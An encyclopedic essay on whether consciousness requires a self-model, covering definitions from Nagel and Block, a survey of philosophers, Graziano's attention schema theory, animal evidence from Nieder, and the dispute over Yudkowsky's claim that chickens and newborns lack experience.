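# Does consciousness require a model of oneself? The dispute over plants, fungi and simple organisms

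## Broad and narrow definitions of consciousness

Consciousness, in the sense that matters most to researchers on animal minds, means having experiences, such as seeing red, tasting salt or feeling pain. Almost everyone agrees that adult humans are conscious. Fewer agree about cats and birds, and fewer still about fish, insects and worms. A few scientists and philosophers also ask whether plants, fungi and single cells are conscious. Psychologists avoided the subject for much of the twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, interest returned after 2000, partly because research on human consciousness grew and partly because people who wanted laws to protect animals had to say which animals can suffer.

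Some writers hold that a conscious being must represent itself in some way, as a body, as a thing that attends, or as a thinker with choices to make. Others think a living thing need only sense its surroundings, evaluate what it finds and respond. A fungus, and perhaps a newborn baby, could meet the second requirement without meeting the first. But the two camps often use "consciousness" to mean different things, and those meanings must be distinguished before any organism can serve as a test.

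### Experience and its neighbours

A system has phenomenal consciousness if there is something it is like to be that system. Most people suppose that there is nothing it is like to be a stone. This widely used definition comes from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked in a 1974 essay what it is like to be a bat. Nagel took for granted that bats have experiences, but he doubted that people could ever work out what those experiences are like, because bats find their prey by echolocation, a sense that humans lack. His definition does not require thought, language or self-knowledge. A creature whose whole mental life was one dull ache would satisfy it. Such a creature would also have sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, although some authors use "sentience" for experience of any kind.

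In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) called consciousness a "mongrel concept", one word for several different things. He admitted that he could not define phenomenal consciousness without circularity and could only point to examples. He mainly wanted to distinguish it from access consciousness. Information is access-conscious when a system can use it in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. In Block's everyday example, a person deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On his account, the person experienced the noise all along but could think and talk about it only from noon. Block conceded that the example rests on introspection.

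Experience and access usually occur together, so a function of one can easily be mistaken for a function of the other. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex have a condition called blindsight: they report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess reliably whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. They do not act on this information unprompted, and several authors concluded that experience must serve to make information available to reason. Block answered that the patients lack access as well as experience, so a fault in access alone could explain the deficit. The same caution applies to inferring that an animal has experiences because it uses information flexibly, though such use may still be evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such use to fever, which is distinct from influenza but a reason to suspect it.

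Wakefulness is also distinct from experience, since a dreaming person has experiences while asleep. Intelligence is distinct from experience too. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued in 2016 that insects have experiences. In a passage that Paco Calvo quotes in *What Is It Like to Be a Plant?* (2017), they caution against a bias towards clever animals, because consciousness may have begun in creatures that do only dull things. Self-consciousness requires much more than feeling does. Block defines it as having a concept of the self and being able to use it to think about oneself. He wrote that dogs may lack this concept, but that this is no reason to deny that they feel pain.

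### Two ways to use the word

Under the broad definition, any living system that senses, evaluates and responds is conscious, including a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The case for this definition rests on continuity across life. Charles Darwin set out to show that the minds of different species form a continuum, and his last book describes experiments on how earthworms handle leaves. In 1908 the psychologist Margaret Floy Washburn extended the question to amoebae, and wrote that "no one can prove the absence of consciousness" even in the simplest living beings. If human minds evolved by small changes from cells that already sensed and responded, any line above the single cell looks arbitrary. A sharp line would also imply that a parent without experience produced offspring with it, which seems strange.

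Evolutionary continuity does not show that simple organisms are conscious. Flight also evolved by small steps, but many animals, including earthworms, cannot fly. Washburn herself claimed only that nobody can disprove consciousness in simple organisms, and she speculated about what it might be like if it exists.

The narrow definition reserves "consciousness" for computation about oneself and one's choices, regardless of what carries it out. An adult who notices that she is angry and decides to put off answering a letter is conscious in this sense. So is any animal, or anything else, that processes its own states and options in a comparable way. The definition involves volition, meaning that the system's own goals control its actions, as opposed to fixed or purely reactive responses. Its advantage is that it still distinguishes some living things from others, whereas on the broad definition,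 calling a worm conscious adds almost nothing to calling it alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people dispute that many kinds of animals are conscious if the word means only that they perceive, attend and respond.

A drawback of the narrow definition is that it excludes the dull ache. It can also make a thinker seem to deny consciousness to more animals than he does. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux has written that human consciousness depends on processes closely tied to language and culture and that it evolved relatively recently. He means the self-knowing kind, which he calls autonoetic, and he accepts that other mammals plausibly have a simpler kind. Readers who miss this distinction could think he denies that other animals experience anything.

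Calvo, a philosopher who studies plant behaviour, falls between the two definitions. He asks Nagel's question about roses and thistles, and he includes inner representation, central coordination, goal-directedness, memory and self-awareness in consciousness. But he says that his main concern is experience, which he thinks some plant species may have evolved and others not. Evidence that a plant remembers something therefore bears directly on memory but only indirectly on experience.

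### The word and the fact

Suppose two biologists agree on everything a certain fungus does. It grows towards a log when it detects one and stops when it detects a poison. One biologist calls the fungus conscious and the other does not. If the first means that it senses, evaluates and responds, and the second means that it has no thoughts about itself, they disagree only about the word, and using a different word for each meaning would end the dispute. Whether the fungus feels anything when it meets the poison is a question of fact, and it would remain even if everyone stopped using the word "consciousness". Biopsychism, the claim that all living things and only they have feeling, is one answer to that question, and it needs evidence that a broad definition of consciousness cannot provide.

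An argument that fungi can suffer can rely on two different meanings of "conscious". Suppose someone argues that a fungus senses a poison and responds to it, that whatever senses and responds is conscious, and that whatever is conscious can suffer, so the fungus can suffer. The second premise is true by definition if "conscious" is used in the broad sense. The third is plausible only if "conscious" means something close to sentient, and nothing in the argument connects the two meanings.

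*Confused as to usefulness of 'consciousness' as a concept*, an essay posted to an online discussion forum, has a good test for this kind of shift in meaning. It replaces "conscious" with the nonsense word "zxcv" in the sentence "We shouldn't eat chickens because they're conscious". A reader then has to ask what zxcv is and why it is a reason not to eat chickens. The same substitution shows that the fungus argument is missing a reason to think that sensing and responding involve suffering. The shift can happen just as easily in the opposite direction, from "the fungus has no thoughts about itself" through "it is not conscious" to "it feels nothing".

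The essay goes further and doubts that the word is useful at all. It compares "consciousness" with "intelligence", which it treats as shorthand for success at many separate tasks. In its example, an athlete with a sports score of 100 beats a rival with a score of 10 at everything except half-court basketball, where the rival always wins. The scores give the wrong prediction for the basketball game, and anyone who knows the past results does not need them. If "consciousness" likewise summarizes abilities, then a full list of what a chicken can do leaves nothing to argue about. A reader objected beneath the essay that the list omits the thing in question, a sense of one's own presence, which the reader notices every time they look for it. The objection is strong for phenomenal consciousness, because two careful people could agree on a complete list of what a fungus detects and does and still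 disagree about whether it feels anything.

Some philosophers think that even the factual question may have no answer in certain cases. Experience might have borderline cases, as baldness does. David Papineau and Peter Carruthers, among others, go further. On Carruthers's account, people form the concept of experience by attending to their own experiences and thinking "that sort of state". This probably fails to pick out one natural kind. Many animals will have some of the relevant properties and lack others, and then nothing settles whether their states are of "that sort". If this is right, the dispute about the fact again becomes a dispute about the word for a large class of organisms. Opponents find it hard to see how there could be no answer to whether a creature feels anything at all.

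### Three grades of self-model

A self-model is a system's internal representation of itself, which the system uses to control what it does. This definition fits very different things.

A bodily self-model represents the body, its position and its movement. A cat relies on one when it judges whether it will fit through a gap in a fence. So does an animal that can tell whether a branch is swaying or only seems to sway because the animal is turning its head.

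An attention schema is a system's simplified internal model of its own attention. It represents what the system is concentrating on, much as a bodily self-model represents where an arm is, but leaves out how nerve cells do the concentrating.

A reflective self-model represents the system as having thoughts and experiences. A person who thinks "I have been worrying all morning" is using one.

For-me-ness, the bare fact that an experience is given to a subject, differs from all of these in involving no thought or image of a self. The grades also differ greatly in how many creatures could have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists kinds of self-awareness ranging from keeping track of how one's own actions change what one senses, through awareness of one's body and of one's mental states, to awareness of oneself as a character in a life story. The most basic kinds are probably widespread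 among animals, while the last may be uniquely human. Unless a writer names the grade, the claim that consciousness requires a self-model could allow most animals to be conscious or exclude human infants, and a reader cannot tell which.

Writers also differ over whether a self-model is necessary for consciousness, meaning that nothing without one is conscious, or sufficient, meaning that everything with one is conscious. Neither claim implies the other. If a bodily self-model is necessary, a plant that lacks one is not conscious, but a bee that has one may or may not be. If a bodily self-model is sufficient, the bee is conscious, and the plant may or may not be. Sufficiency is harder to defend for bodily self-models, because a factory robot keeps a record of its own joint angles and uses it to steer its arm. Anyone who calls a bodily self-model sufficient must either accept that the robot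 is conscious or explain what its record lacks.

According to Calvo's summary, Barron and Klein treat central coordination of behaviour as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. They exclude the box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora*, which has several types of eye and steers around underwater roots, because separate subsystems produce its responses without central coordination. They also exclude the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has a centralised nervous system, because it seems unable to act on anything beyond its immediate surroundings.

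Most evidence about animals is weaker than either kind of claim needs. Researchers usually look for markers, which are observable features that make it more likely that a system is conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to the shine and malleability that early scientists used to identify gold before anyone knew about atomic structure. Some of those samples turned out not to be gold. Even a system with many markers might not be conscious, and researchers with different theories draw up different lists of markers. Some lists may also rest on the anthropocentric assumption that a feature is necessary for consciousness just because humans have it.

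### What people have in mind

In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, Andrew Critch describes how he informally investigated what people mean by "consciousness". Between 2008 and 2018 he talked to dozens of people, mostly academics in cognitive science, artificial intelligence and mathematics, usually for one to three hours each. He first asked "Are you conscious?" and set aside the three or so who did not say yes. He asked the others how they could tell. When they answered with near-synonyms such as "awareness" or "experience", he asked them to describe the structure of the process, including its parts and subprocesses, in terms that would in principle let someone check another mind or object for it. He often had to press them two to five times before they did.

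Critch remembers seventeen different answers from roughly thirty conversations about what people mean by "consciousness", none given by more than about three people. Introspection and a sense of purpose were each named by about three. About two people each named pleasure and pain, being awake, the coherence of experience, the awareness of awareness, and proprioception, the sense of where one's body and limbs are. One person named the sense of balance. By Critch's rough counts, some eight people described a reflective self-model and about three described a bodily one. More than 80 per cent of those who heard the other answers seemed surprised by them. Critch concluded that people use the word for whatever inner experience they value for its own sake. He calls the result a "conflationary alliance", in which people can agree that consciousness matters because they do not notice that they mean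 different things by it.

Critch took few notes, reported from memory and suspects that he remembers repeated answers best. His method was also very unlikely to turn up the broad definition, because he asked people to introspect, which can't teach them about organisms such as amoebae.

A more serious objection came from a commenter, who argued that Critch had ruled out the neutral words people agree on by rejecting "awareness" and "experience" as answers. That left the interviewees to speculate about mechanism, where people differ. Before the discovery of atoms, people asked to describe the working parts of matter would have given many answers while all talking about the same stuff. The defence was that consciousness is almost certainly a physical process, that the interviewees were observing it in themselves, and that their descriptions were coherent and different. But a person can refer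 to a process without knowing which process it is, so the commenter could grant that consciousness is physical and keep the objection. The interviews are therefore evidence that people disagree about what consciousness consists of, but poor evidence that they have no common subject. The disagreement still matters for an organism such as a fungus, because someone who thinks of proprioception and someone who thinks of introspection will look for different things in it.

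A survey of professional philosophers gives firmer numbers on what people call conscious. In October and November 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, sent a long questionnaire to 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 completed it. One question asked which groups have some conscious members, and respondents judged each group separately. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the following figures for the 1,092 who answered that question.

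| Group | Accept or lean towards | Reject or lean against |
|---|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95.15% | 0.18% |
| Cats | 88.55% | 3.94% |
| Newborn babies | 84.34% | 4.85% |
| Fish | 65.29% | 14.74% |
| Flies | 34.52% | 38.37% |
| Worms | 24.18% | 46.61% |
| Plants | 7.23% | 79.67% |

A survey of philosophers is weak evidence about what a fly feels, and most of these respondents were asked the question because they had volunteered for extra items. The figures are better evidence of how specialists use the word "conscious". Worms and plants are plainly conscious on the broad definition, yet only about a quarter of respondents say worms are conscious, and about one in fourteen says plants are. If consciousness required a reflective self-model, newborns would be doubtful cases at best, but 84 per cent of respondents say they are conscious. Most respondents seem to have had phenomenal consciousness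 in mind and to have judged how likely each group is to have it. They were almost evenly divided on flies, with about 27 per cent taking neither side.

Even here, respondents may have understood "conscious" in different ways. A blog post on the results, *materialism remains the majority view but only just* (2021), points to an apparent inconsistency over panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. Only 2 per cent of respondents accepted that particles are conscious, but PhilPapers reports 7.55 per cent support for panpsychism on a separate question. Some panpsychists may think a particle's experience is too slight to be called "conscious", and others may attribute experience to something larger than single particles. The survey did not ask about fungi or single cells.

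## Attention schema theory: consciousness as a model of one's own attention

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, bases his theory of consciousness on the attention schema, a brain's simplified model of its own attention. He argues that a brain cannot control its attention well without information about that attention, and that this information leads people to say they are aware of things. By "awareness" he means phenomenal consciousness. If he is right, an organism with no attention to control is not conscious, which would exclude plants and fungi.

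### From competing signals to a model of attention

Graziano uses "attention" to mean a competition among signals in a nervous system, in which the winners have more influence on memory and behaviour. A crab's eye has many light detectors, each with a neuron that inhibits the neurons next to it. When a blurry spot of light falls on the eye, the most brightly lit neuron suppresses its neighbours, which sharpens the edge of the spot. In a Lit Hub excerpt from his book *Rethinking Consciousness* (2019), Graziano calls this arguably the simplest example of attention and says that the same mechanism operates at every stage of the human nervous system.

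A sudden flash can win the competition through its strength alone. A brain can also bias the competition towards whatever suits its current task, as when someone searching a crowd for a friend in a red coat starts to notice everything red. Psychologists call this top-down, voluntary or endogenous attention. The effects of this bias can last, whereas a flash gives its location only a brief advantage, then a brief disadvantage.

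Graziano borrows the next step of his argument from engineering, where a controller often works better with a model of what it controls. To move an arm, the brain uses its bodily self-model to predict what a command will do, so errors in the model cause errors in movement. Graziano and Webb (2015) point out in *The attention schema theory* that people who can't feel or see their arm have trouble even holding it still. By analogy, a brain that directs its own attention should have a model of where that attention is, how it moves and what it does to memory and decisions.

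The model leaves out neurons because information about them doesn't help the brain steer attention, just as the brain's model of the arm leaves out tendons and blood vessels. The result is a sketch of something inside the person that has no physical parts but takes hold of objects and lets the person react to them. Graziano thinks that people are describing this sketch when they describe their awareness. He compares it to the way the visual system represents white, as pure brightness with no colour in it. Newton showed that white light is a mixture of colours, but knowing this does not change how white looks.

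### Three models and an apple

Graziano and Webb (2017), in *From Sponge to Human*, illustrate the theory with a man looking at an apple. His brain contains a model of the apple, including its colour, shape and location, and a model of himself, including his body, memories and goals. It also contains a model of the relation between the two, which is his attention to the apple.

Graziano and Webb then imagine questioning him, and treat his capacity for language as a search engine for the three models. He can say that the apple is red and round, and that he is friendly and comes from Buffalo. When asked how he is related to the apple, he says that he has "a mental possession" of it. When asked what physical properties this possession has, he finds none in his models, so he replies that it has none, but that it is somewhere inside him and lets him react to the apple. He calls it his consciousness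 of the apple. If someone tells him that he is only reading out the contents of internal models, he rejects the idea, because nothing in the models identifies them as models.

Without the model of attention, he could report that there is a person and that there is an apple, but he would have no basis for saying "I am aware of the apple". Under this theory, consciousness therefore requires more than a bodily self-model. It does not require a reflective one, because the brain builds its attention schema automatically, and an animal could have a schema without ever thinking about it. Graziano considers the theory related to higher-order theories, according to which a mental state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state.

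### Attention without awareness

If awareness is the model that helps control attention, people should be able to attend to something they are unaware of, but their attention should be less stable. Taylor Webb, Graziano and colleagues tested this in 2015 with a small dot that flashed on one side of a screen. A test image followed on the same side or the other, and participants pressed a key to identify it. The dot drew attention to its side, so people responded faster to images there, and the size of this advantage measured how much attention the dot had drawn. The experimenters also flashed a ring around the dot's position. People saw the dot when the ring came 100 milliseconds later, but not when it came 50 milliseconds later.

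The unseen dot still drew attention. About 270 milliseconds after it appeared, it drew significantly more attention than a seen dot, and by 590 milliseconds it drew less. Attention to the seen dot declined gradually. This fits the prediction, but the earlier ring may also have disrupted the processing of the dot in other ways, which could have made attention unsteady without any loss of a model of attention.

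Graziano's laboratory has also disrupted activity in part of the temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain involved in judging what other people are aware of. Participants then became worse at noticing brief stimuli themselves, while disrupting other regions did not have this effect. Graziano and Webb take this as evidence that people use overlapping brain mechanisms to attribute awareness to themselves and to others.

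No human experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to test the prediction about control directly. *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access* reports three experiments on cues shown to one eye. The cues sped up responses at 100 milliseconds, although participants had performed no better than chance when asked which eye had received them. These results are further evidence of attention without awareness, but they do not show whether awareness improves control.

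*Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) uses Graziano's theory as a good example of how to build a theory of consciousness, and separates two inferences in it. The first is that the brain has an attention schema, because awareness is linked to better control of attention. The second is that the contents of this schema are the information behind statements such as "I am aware of X". The dot experiment supports at most the first inference, because a brain could use one model to steer attention and base its reports of awareness on something else.

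### Does a controller need a model?

In *Speculations on the Evolution of Awareness* (2014), Graziano said only that an internal model is useful to a control system. In 2017 he and Webb called it a fundamental principle that any effective control system needs one. The difference matters for animals because, if control is possible without a model, an animal's control of its attention does not prove that it has an attention schema.

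The stronger claim is usually supported by citing Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". Ruffini (2025) writes in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that mathematicians have proved such theorems only in limited settings. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) write in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby did not prove what their title states. The 1970 theorem covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", and researchers have built many artificial agents that do their tasks with no apparent model.

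Virgo and colleagues prove a more general theorem with a weaker idea of a model. Suppose that an agent can be in various states *x* and its environment in various states *y*. An observer decides which pairs (*x*, *y*) count as good. For a thermostat, these might be all the pairs in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set *R* of good pairs is closed, meaning that once the agent and environment are in *R* they never leave it. The observer can then assign a "belief" to each state of the agent:

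ψ(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *R*}

An agent in state *x* "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that *R* pairs with *x*. Because the agent and environment never leave *R*, these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new input. We can therefore interpret every good regulator as having a model.

But the theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its single "belief" never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. A detective's model, by contrast, changes as she eliminates suspects. Graziano's theory needs a model that likewise changes as attention shifts, and that the brain can use in its reports. The theorem does not guarantee that every brain that controls its attention has such a model.

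Computer simulations give better support. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) trained an artificial agent to catch a ball falling through a noisy grid. For attention, the agent had a small window it could move to clear the noise inside it. It could also move a square on a separate display. In an earlier study, Andrew Wilterson and Graziano had wired such a display to copy the window's position. Piefke and colleagues did not link the two, and the agent learned to use the square to keep track of its window. Its tracking score averaged 3.74 out of 4. The score fell to 0.93 when the researchers randomised the square's movements, and an agent trained without the square averaged −0.39.

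The square gave only hints about where the window was, but an agent with an exact copy did no better. The square helped most at intermediate levels of noise. When the noise turned everything outside the window black, the square added little because the window was easy to find from the picture alone. These results suggest that an attention schema is useful when attention is hard to track by other means. This is probably the case for a person whose attention moves between a conversation and a memory, but less clearly so for an animal whose attention mostly goes where its eyes point.

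An attention schema may also help a system understand other minds. Farrell and Ziman (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, report that networks with an added attention schema judged the attention of other networks more accurately and cooperated better on a joint painting task. But *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) points out that Wilterson and Graziano's simulation did not test the subjective side of the theory. The later simulations did not test it either. They all show how an attention schema can be useful, but few people would conclude that the ball-catching agent is aware of the ball.

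Some readers of the theory seem committed to that conclusion. Rahimian (2021), in *Consciousness in Solitude*, writes that a system is conscious as long as it has an attention schema. Graziano and Webb treat the schema as necessary but not sufficient. In their view, consciousness also depends on what information the schema contains, and they use this to decide which animals to include.

### From sponges to mammals

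Sponges have no nervous system, and their ancestors may have split from those of other animals 700 million years ago or earlier. Hydras, small relatives of jellyfish, have a simple net of nerves. A poke anywhere makes the whole animal twitch, and its signals compete little, if at all. Signals do compete in crabs and other arthropods, but Graziano and Webb consider this only a precursor of consciousness. They deny that either a crab's eye or a human retina has any experience.

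Vertebrates have a central controller of attention, the optic tectum, which combines several senses and turns the eyes, head and body towards whatever matters most. It probably evolved about 520 million years ago. In mammals, the cortex adds a second layer of control, which can direct attention to something at the edge of vision without moving the eyes, or to a memory or a thought. Birds and reptiles have a structure related to the cortex, called the wulst.

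Graziano and Webb exclude plants, fungi, bacteria and sponges because they hold that only nervous systems have attention. This is partly true by definition, since they define attention as a way of allocating neural resources. Someone who found competing signals and a model of that competition in a plant could accept most of the theory and still reject the exclusion.

In their 2017 chapter, Graziano and Webb expect some form of attention schema in almost every animal with a nervous system, but they suggest that awareness as humans usually conceive it may be limited to reptiles, birds and mammals. They reconcile these claims by distinguishing what different schemas represent. A schema that serves the optic tectum has to represent little more than movements of the eyes, head and body, while one that serves the cortex must also represent attention to thoughts and memories and how attention affects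 later behaviour. On their account, fish and frogs therefore have something that works like consciousness, but most people would not recognise it as such.

This solution relies on guesses about what each model would need to contain, because nobody has determined what a fish's attention schema contains. The case for reptiles is especially weak because it depends on the wulst, and Graziano and Webb say that its role in controlling attention is unknown. Their claim about almost every animal with a nervous system also goes further than their argument supports. The argument concerns animals that control their attention, and a crab's eye can sharpen an edge without any central control.

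Graziano's later lists differ from the 2017 one. In the 2019 book, he says flies probably have central attention and octopuses probably have models of their own bodies, but he leaves open whether octopuses are conscious. If a machine put the information in an octopus's brain into words, he thinks it would say "There is a fish", but he does not know whether it would add that seeing the fish feels like something. In *Consciousness and the attention schema* (Graziano, 2020), he replies to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had suggested that humans need an attention schema and dogs do not. Graziano argues more firmly here that any creature that can direct its own attention must have some kind of attention schema. He guesses that most mammals and birds have one that works much like the human one, but he does not include reptiles in that guess, although they were on the 2017 list.

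### Which vertebrates direct their own attention?

*In search for consciousness in animals* (Nieder, 2022) reviewed the evidence for two markers of consciousness, voluntary attention and working memory. Working memory briefly keeps information active so that an animal can use it. In the standard test, an animal sees a sample picture, waits while the screen is blank and then picks out the same picture from several. The sample changes from trial to trial, so the animal cannot succeed by learning that one picture always brings a reward. To test voluntary attention, researchers show a cue in the middle of a screen, and the animal uses a learned rule to predict which side a target will appear on. If it directs its attention to that side, it responds faster or more accurately to targets there. The cue appears in the middle because a flash at the target's location would test only reflexive attention.

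The table sets Nieder's findings beside Graziano and Webb's suggestions.

| Group | Graziano and Webb, 2017 | Working memory (Nieder) | Voluntary attention (Nieder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | At least simple conscious experience | Strong evidence | Strong evidence |
| Birds | At least simple conscious experience | Strong evidence | Strong evidence |
| Reptiles | At least simple conscious experience | No evidence | No evidence |
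| Amphibians | A precursor | No evidence | No evidence |
| Fish | A precursor | Partial evidence | Partial evidence |

Monkeys, rats, dogs, dolphins, pigeons and crows all pass the matching test. The evidence on voluntary attention comes from fewer species, mainly monkeys, rodents, chickens and owls. Zebrafish barely passed a matching test with delays of three to four seconds, and four archerfish failed it. In another experiment, archerfish responded faster to targets on the side that a cue predicted, but they soon became slower on that side, as happens in reflexive attention. The fish may have had very brief voluntary control, or may only have learned to associate the cue with the target.

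Nieder concludes that mammals and birds are conscious and that there is no evidence of consciousness in reptiles or amphibians. He argues that abilities nobody has found after decades of research are most likely absent. This argument is weak for reptiles, because by his own account nobody has trained them on either test. Archerfish, by contrast, were tested and failed one of them. Nieder also treats an animal with both markers as conscious, although he describes the markers as necessary for consciousness but perhaps not sufficient. Other researchers dispute his assumption that working memory is always conscious.

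Nieder's review does not test Graziano's theory, because he looked for voluntary attention, not a model of it. Both writers are still most confident about consciousness in mammals and birds. They differ over reptiles, for which there is little evidence, and over fish, which Nieder thinks may have a rudimentary form of experience.

### The experience or the claim to have it

Several philosophers and scientists have objected that Graziano explains why a brain says it is conscious but not why it is conscious, since someone with toothache feels pain and does not merely believe that it hurts.

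Graziano answers that people can report only what their brains have information about. Blood flows through the brain in a complex, changing pattern, but nobody can sense this pattern by introspection because the brain has no accessible model of it. So people can report an experience only if something in the brain also represents it, and the brain's models are never fully accurate.

Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, develops this answer into a defence of illusionism, the view that experience as people describe it is a misdescription by the brain. He says that most theories try to explain how neurons produce a feeling (Arrow A) but neglect how the feeling could then change neurons' activity so that a person could think and talk about it (Arrow B). If feelings were something beyond physical processes, neurons would need detectors for them, and nobody has found any. Graziano concludes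 that reports of experience come from a model of something physical, and that the best candidate is attention.

Graziano rejects the extreme version of illusionism, which holds that the model represents nothing. A model that takes substantial resources would be unlikely to evolve if it represented nothing, and people across cultures seem to have much the same one. He prefers the word "caricature" to "illusion" because a caricature depicts something real.

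Arrow B is a serious problem for anyone who thinks feelings are separate from the brain's physical workings, but less so for those who think a pain is a process in the brain, because that process can affect neurons like any other. Graziano would reply that people's descriptions of the process may still be wrong. That is plausible, but it does not show that a creature without a model of its experience has no experience. Blood flows through the brain whether or not the brain models it, and a fish might likewise feel pain without its brain representing it as being in pain.

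Graziano would reject the comparison, because he does not think there is a further feeling to find beyond attention and the brain's sketchy model of it. He thinks asking which part of the system contains the consciousness is a badly formed question, like asking which part of a car contains the driving. If he is right, asking whether a fish feels pain amounts to asking what its brain represents about its own attention, which researchers could in principle find out. If he is wrong, his theory may still explain why people talk about their experiences, but it gives no reason to deny experience to an animal that lacks an attention schema.

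## The claim that chickens and newborns are not conscious

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, sets a much stricter requirement for consciousness than Graziano does. He holds that a creature without a reflective self-model has no experiences, and he concludes that chickens feel nothing and that newborn babies almost certainly feel nothing either. He is making a factual claim about which creatures have experiences, not just choosing to define the word "consciousness" narrowly.

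### The argument

In a 2014 Facebook post, Yudkowsky argued that a pig grunting with satisfaction lacks the reflective thinking needed for there to be "someone to experience that pleasure". Most people suppose that the pig has a simpler version of human pleasure. He compares the pig to a simple neural network, a program that learns by adjusting its internal numbers after each error. Few people think the program feels pain as it adjusts them, and he thinks this is because they don't picture anyone inside it. They do picture someone inside a pig, an "inner listener", and he thinks they are probably wrong.

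*I Really Don't Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky's Position on Consciousness*, a 2021 essay by Jemist on the forum LessWrong, quotes more of his reasoning. Yudkowsky wrote that once there is a "cognitively reflective, self-modely thing", even a process as simple as a neural network's adjustments will feel like something if it runs on top of it. He would be "truly shocked" to find that newborns are sentient, by which he means that they have any experience at all. He still opposes hurting them, because the pain might make their lives worse once they are sentient.

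His argument has this structure:

1. A pleasure or pain feels like something only if there is someone it happens to.
2. Detecting damage and learning from it do not, by themselves, produce such a someone.
3. Only a reflective self-model does, because it represents the system as a person to whom things happen.
4. Chickens, pigs and newborn babies have no reflective self-model.
5. Therefore chickens, pigs and newborn babies feel nothing.

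The argument that chickens and newborns are not conscious requires only that a reflective self-model be necessary for experience, not that it be sufficient. Jemist read Yudkowsky as claiming both, and a commenter replied that he claims only necessity. Yudkowsky's remark about simple processes does sound like a claim of sufficiency, however.

Yudkowsky applies the same standard to adults. He is "not totally sure" that people are conscious in flow, when they are so absorbed in an activity that they stop thinking about themselves. He also takes seriously the idea that he is conscious only when he wonders whether he is. If so, a person must be using a reflective self-model to be conscious, not just have one. A violinist absorbed in playing might feel nothing for most of a concert and later, on remembering it, believe that she had felt a great deal.

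Yudkowsky has not published a full defence of premise 3, but his colleague Nate Soares reconstructed one in a reply to Jemist. Soares's reconstruction starts from what people say about consciousness, because their talk can be observed, whereas the word itself may stand for a confusion. For example, people say that red has a quality no words can convey, and schoolchildren wonder whether another child's green looks like their own blue. A good theory would describe the mental process that leads people to say these things. Researchers could then see which parts of the process deserve the name "consciousness" and look for signs of them in other animals. Soares believes that Yudkowsky has done at least some of this work, listed many things a mind must do to be conscious, and found no sign that chickens do them.

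### The dispute of late 2025

In 2021 Yudkowsky mocked people who worried about the suffering of chickens but not of GPT-3, an early language model, and said that neither was sentient. In late 2025 he posted on Twitter that chickens have no qualia, the felt qualities of experience. The post went viral, and readers found similar remarks he had made about babies. In 2015 he had written that he would be more surprised to learn that a newborn was sentient than that a cow was, and in 2023 he had argued at a conference that newborns are not conscious.

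Rival Voices, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Thinks Chickens (and Babies) Aren’t Conscious and I Know Why*, called the position coherent but implausible, and compared it to a view about refrigerator lights. Most people think experience is like a light that stays on even when the door is closed. For Yudkowsky, opening the door turns the light on, so anyone who checks finds it on and wrongly concludes that it was on all along. Introspection therefore cannot settle the matter, because a person who looks for an experience is already reflecting.

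A Rival Voices post traces the whole dispute to Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness, and suggests that Yudkowsky allows no phenomenal consciousness without access consciousness. A footnote in the post describes his position more accurately, as a higher-order theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block thinks many animals have access consciousness. A hen that remembers where the grain is and walks round a fence to reach it may well have access to that information. Yudkowsky would still deny that she experiences anything, because she does not represent herself as the one who sees the grain.

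*Eliezer Yudkowsky's View On Consciousness Doesn't Make Any Sense* raises three objections. The view fits the neuroscience badly, it is very specific but has no strong argument behind it, and even someone fairly sure of it should not be sure enough to neglect animal welfare. To support the first objection, the essay says that nearly all researchers on animal consciousness accept that mammals, birds and human infants are conscious, because they behave as if they are. This will not persuade Yudkowsky much, since premise 2 denies that such behaviour requires feeling. The other two objections do not depend on how animals behave.

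Other critics cited people who describe vivid experiences with little or no sense of self during meditation or drug use. A defender replied that noticing the vividness is itself a kind of self-reflection.

### Higher-order thoughts

Philosophers had developed theories like Yudkowsky's decades earlier. The best known is by the American philosopher David Rosenthal, who published an early version in 1986. Rosenthal starts from the idea that a mental state is not conscious if the person in it is wholly unaware of being in it. He concludes that a state is conscious when the person has a higher-order thought, which is a thought that she is in that state. A woman with a conscious headache has both the headache and, at about the same time, the thought that she has one. The thought must not seem to her to rest on inference, as it would if she saw herself scowling in a mirror and concluded that her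 head must hurt.

If the higher-order thought had to be conscious too, it would need a further thought about it, and so on without end. Rosenthal avoids this by saying that higher-order thoughts are usually unconscious. A person notices one only when she introspects, which takes a third layer of thought. His theory therefore differs from Yudkowsky's suggestion about flow. The violinist can have conscious experiences all evening without noticing her thoughts about her own states.

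Rosenthal also thinks that infants and many nonhuman animals could have higher-order thoughts, because these require only a very simple concept of oneself as distinct from everything else. Someone can therefore accept that experience requires a representation of one's own mental states and still think that chickens have experiences. Rosenthal and Yudkowsky disagree about how sophisticated that representation must be.

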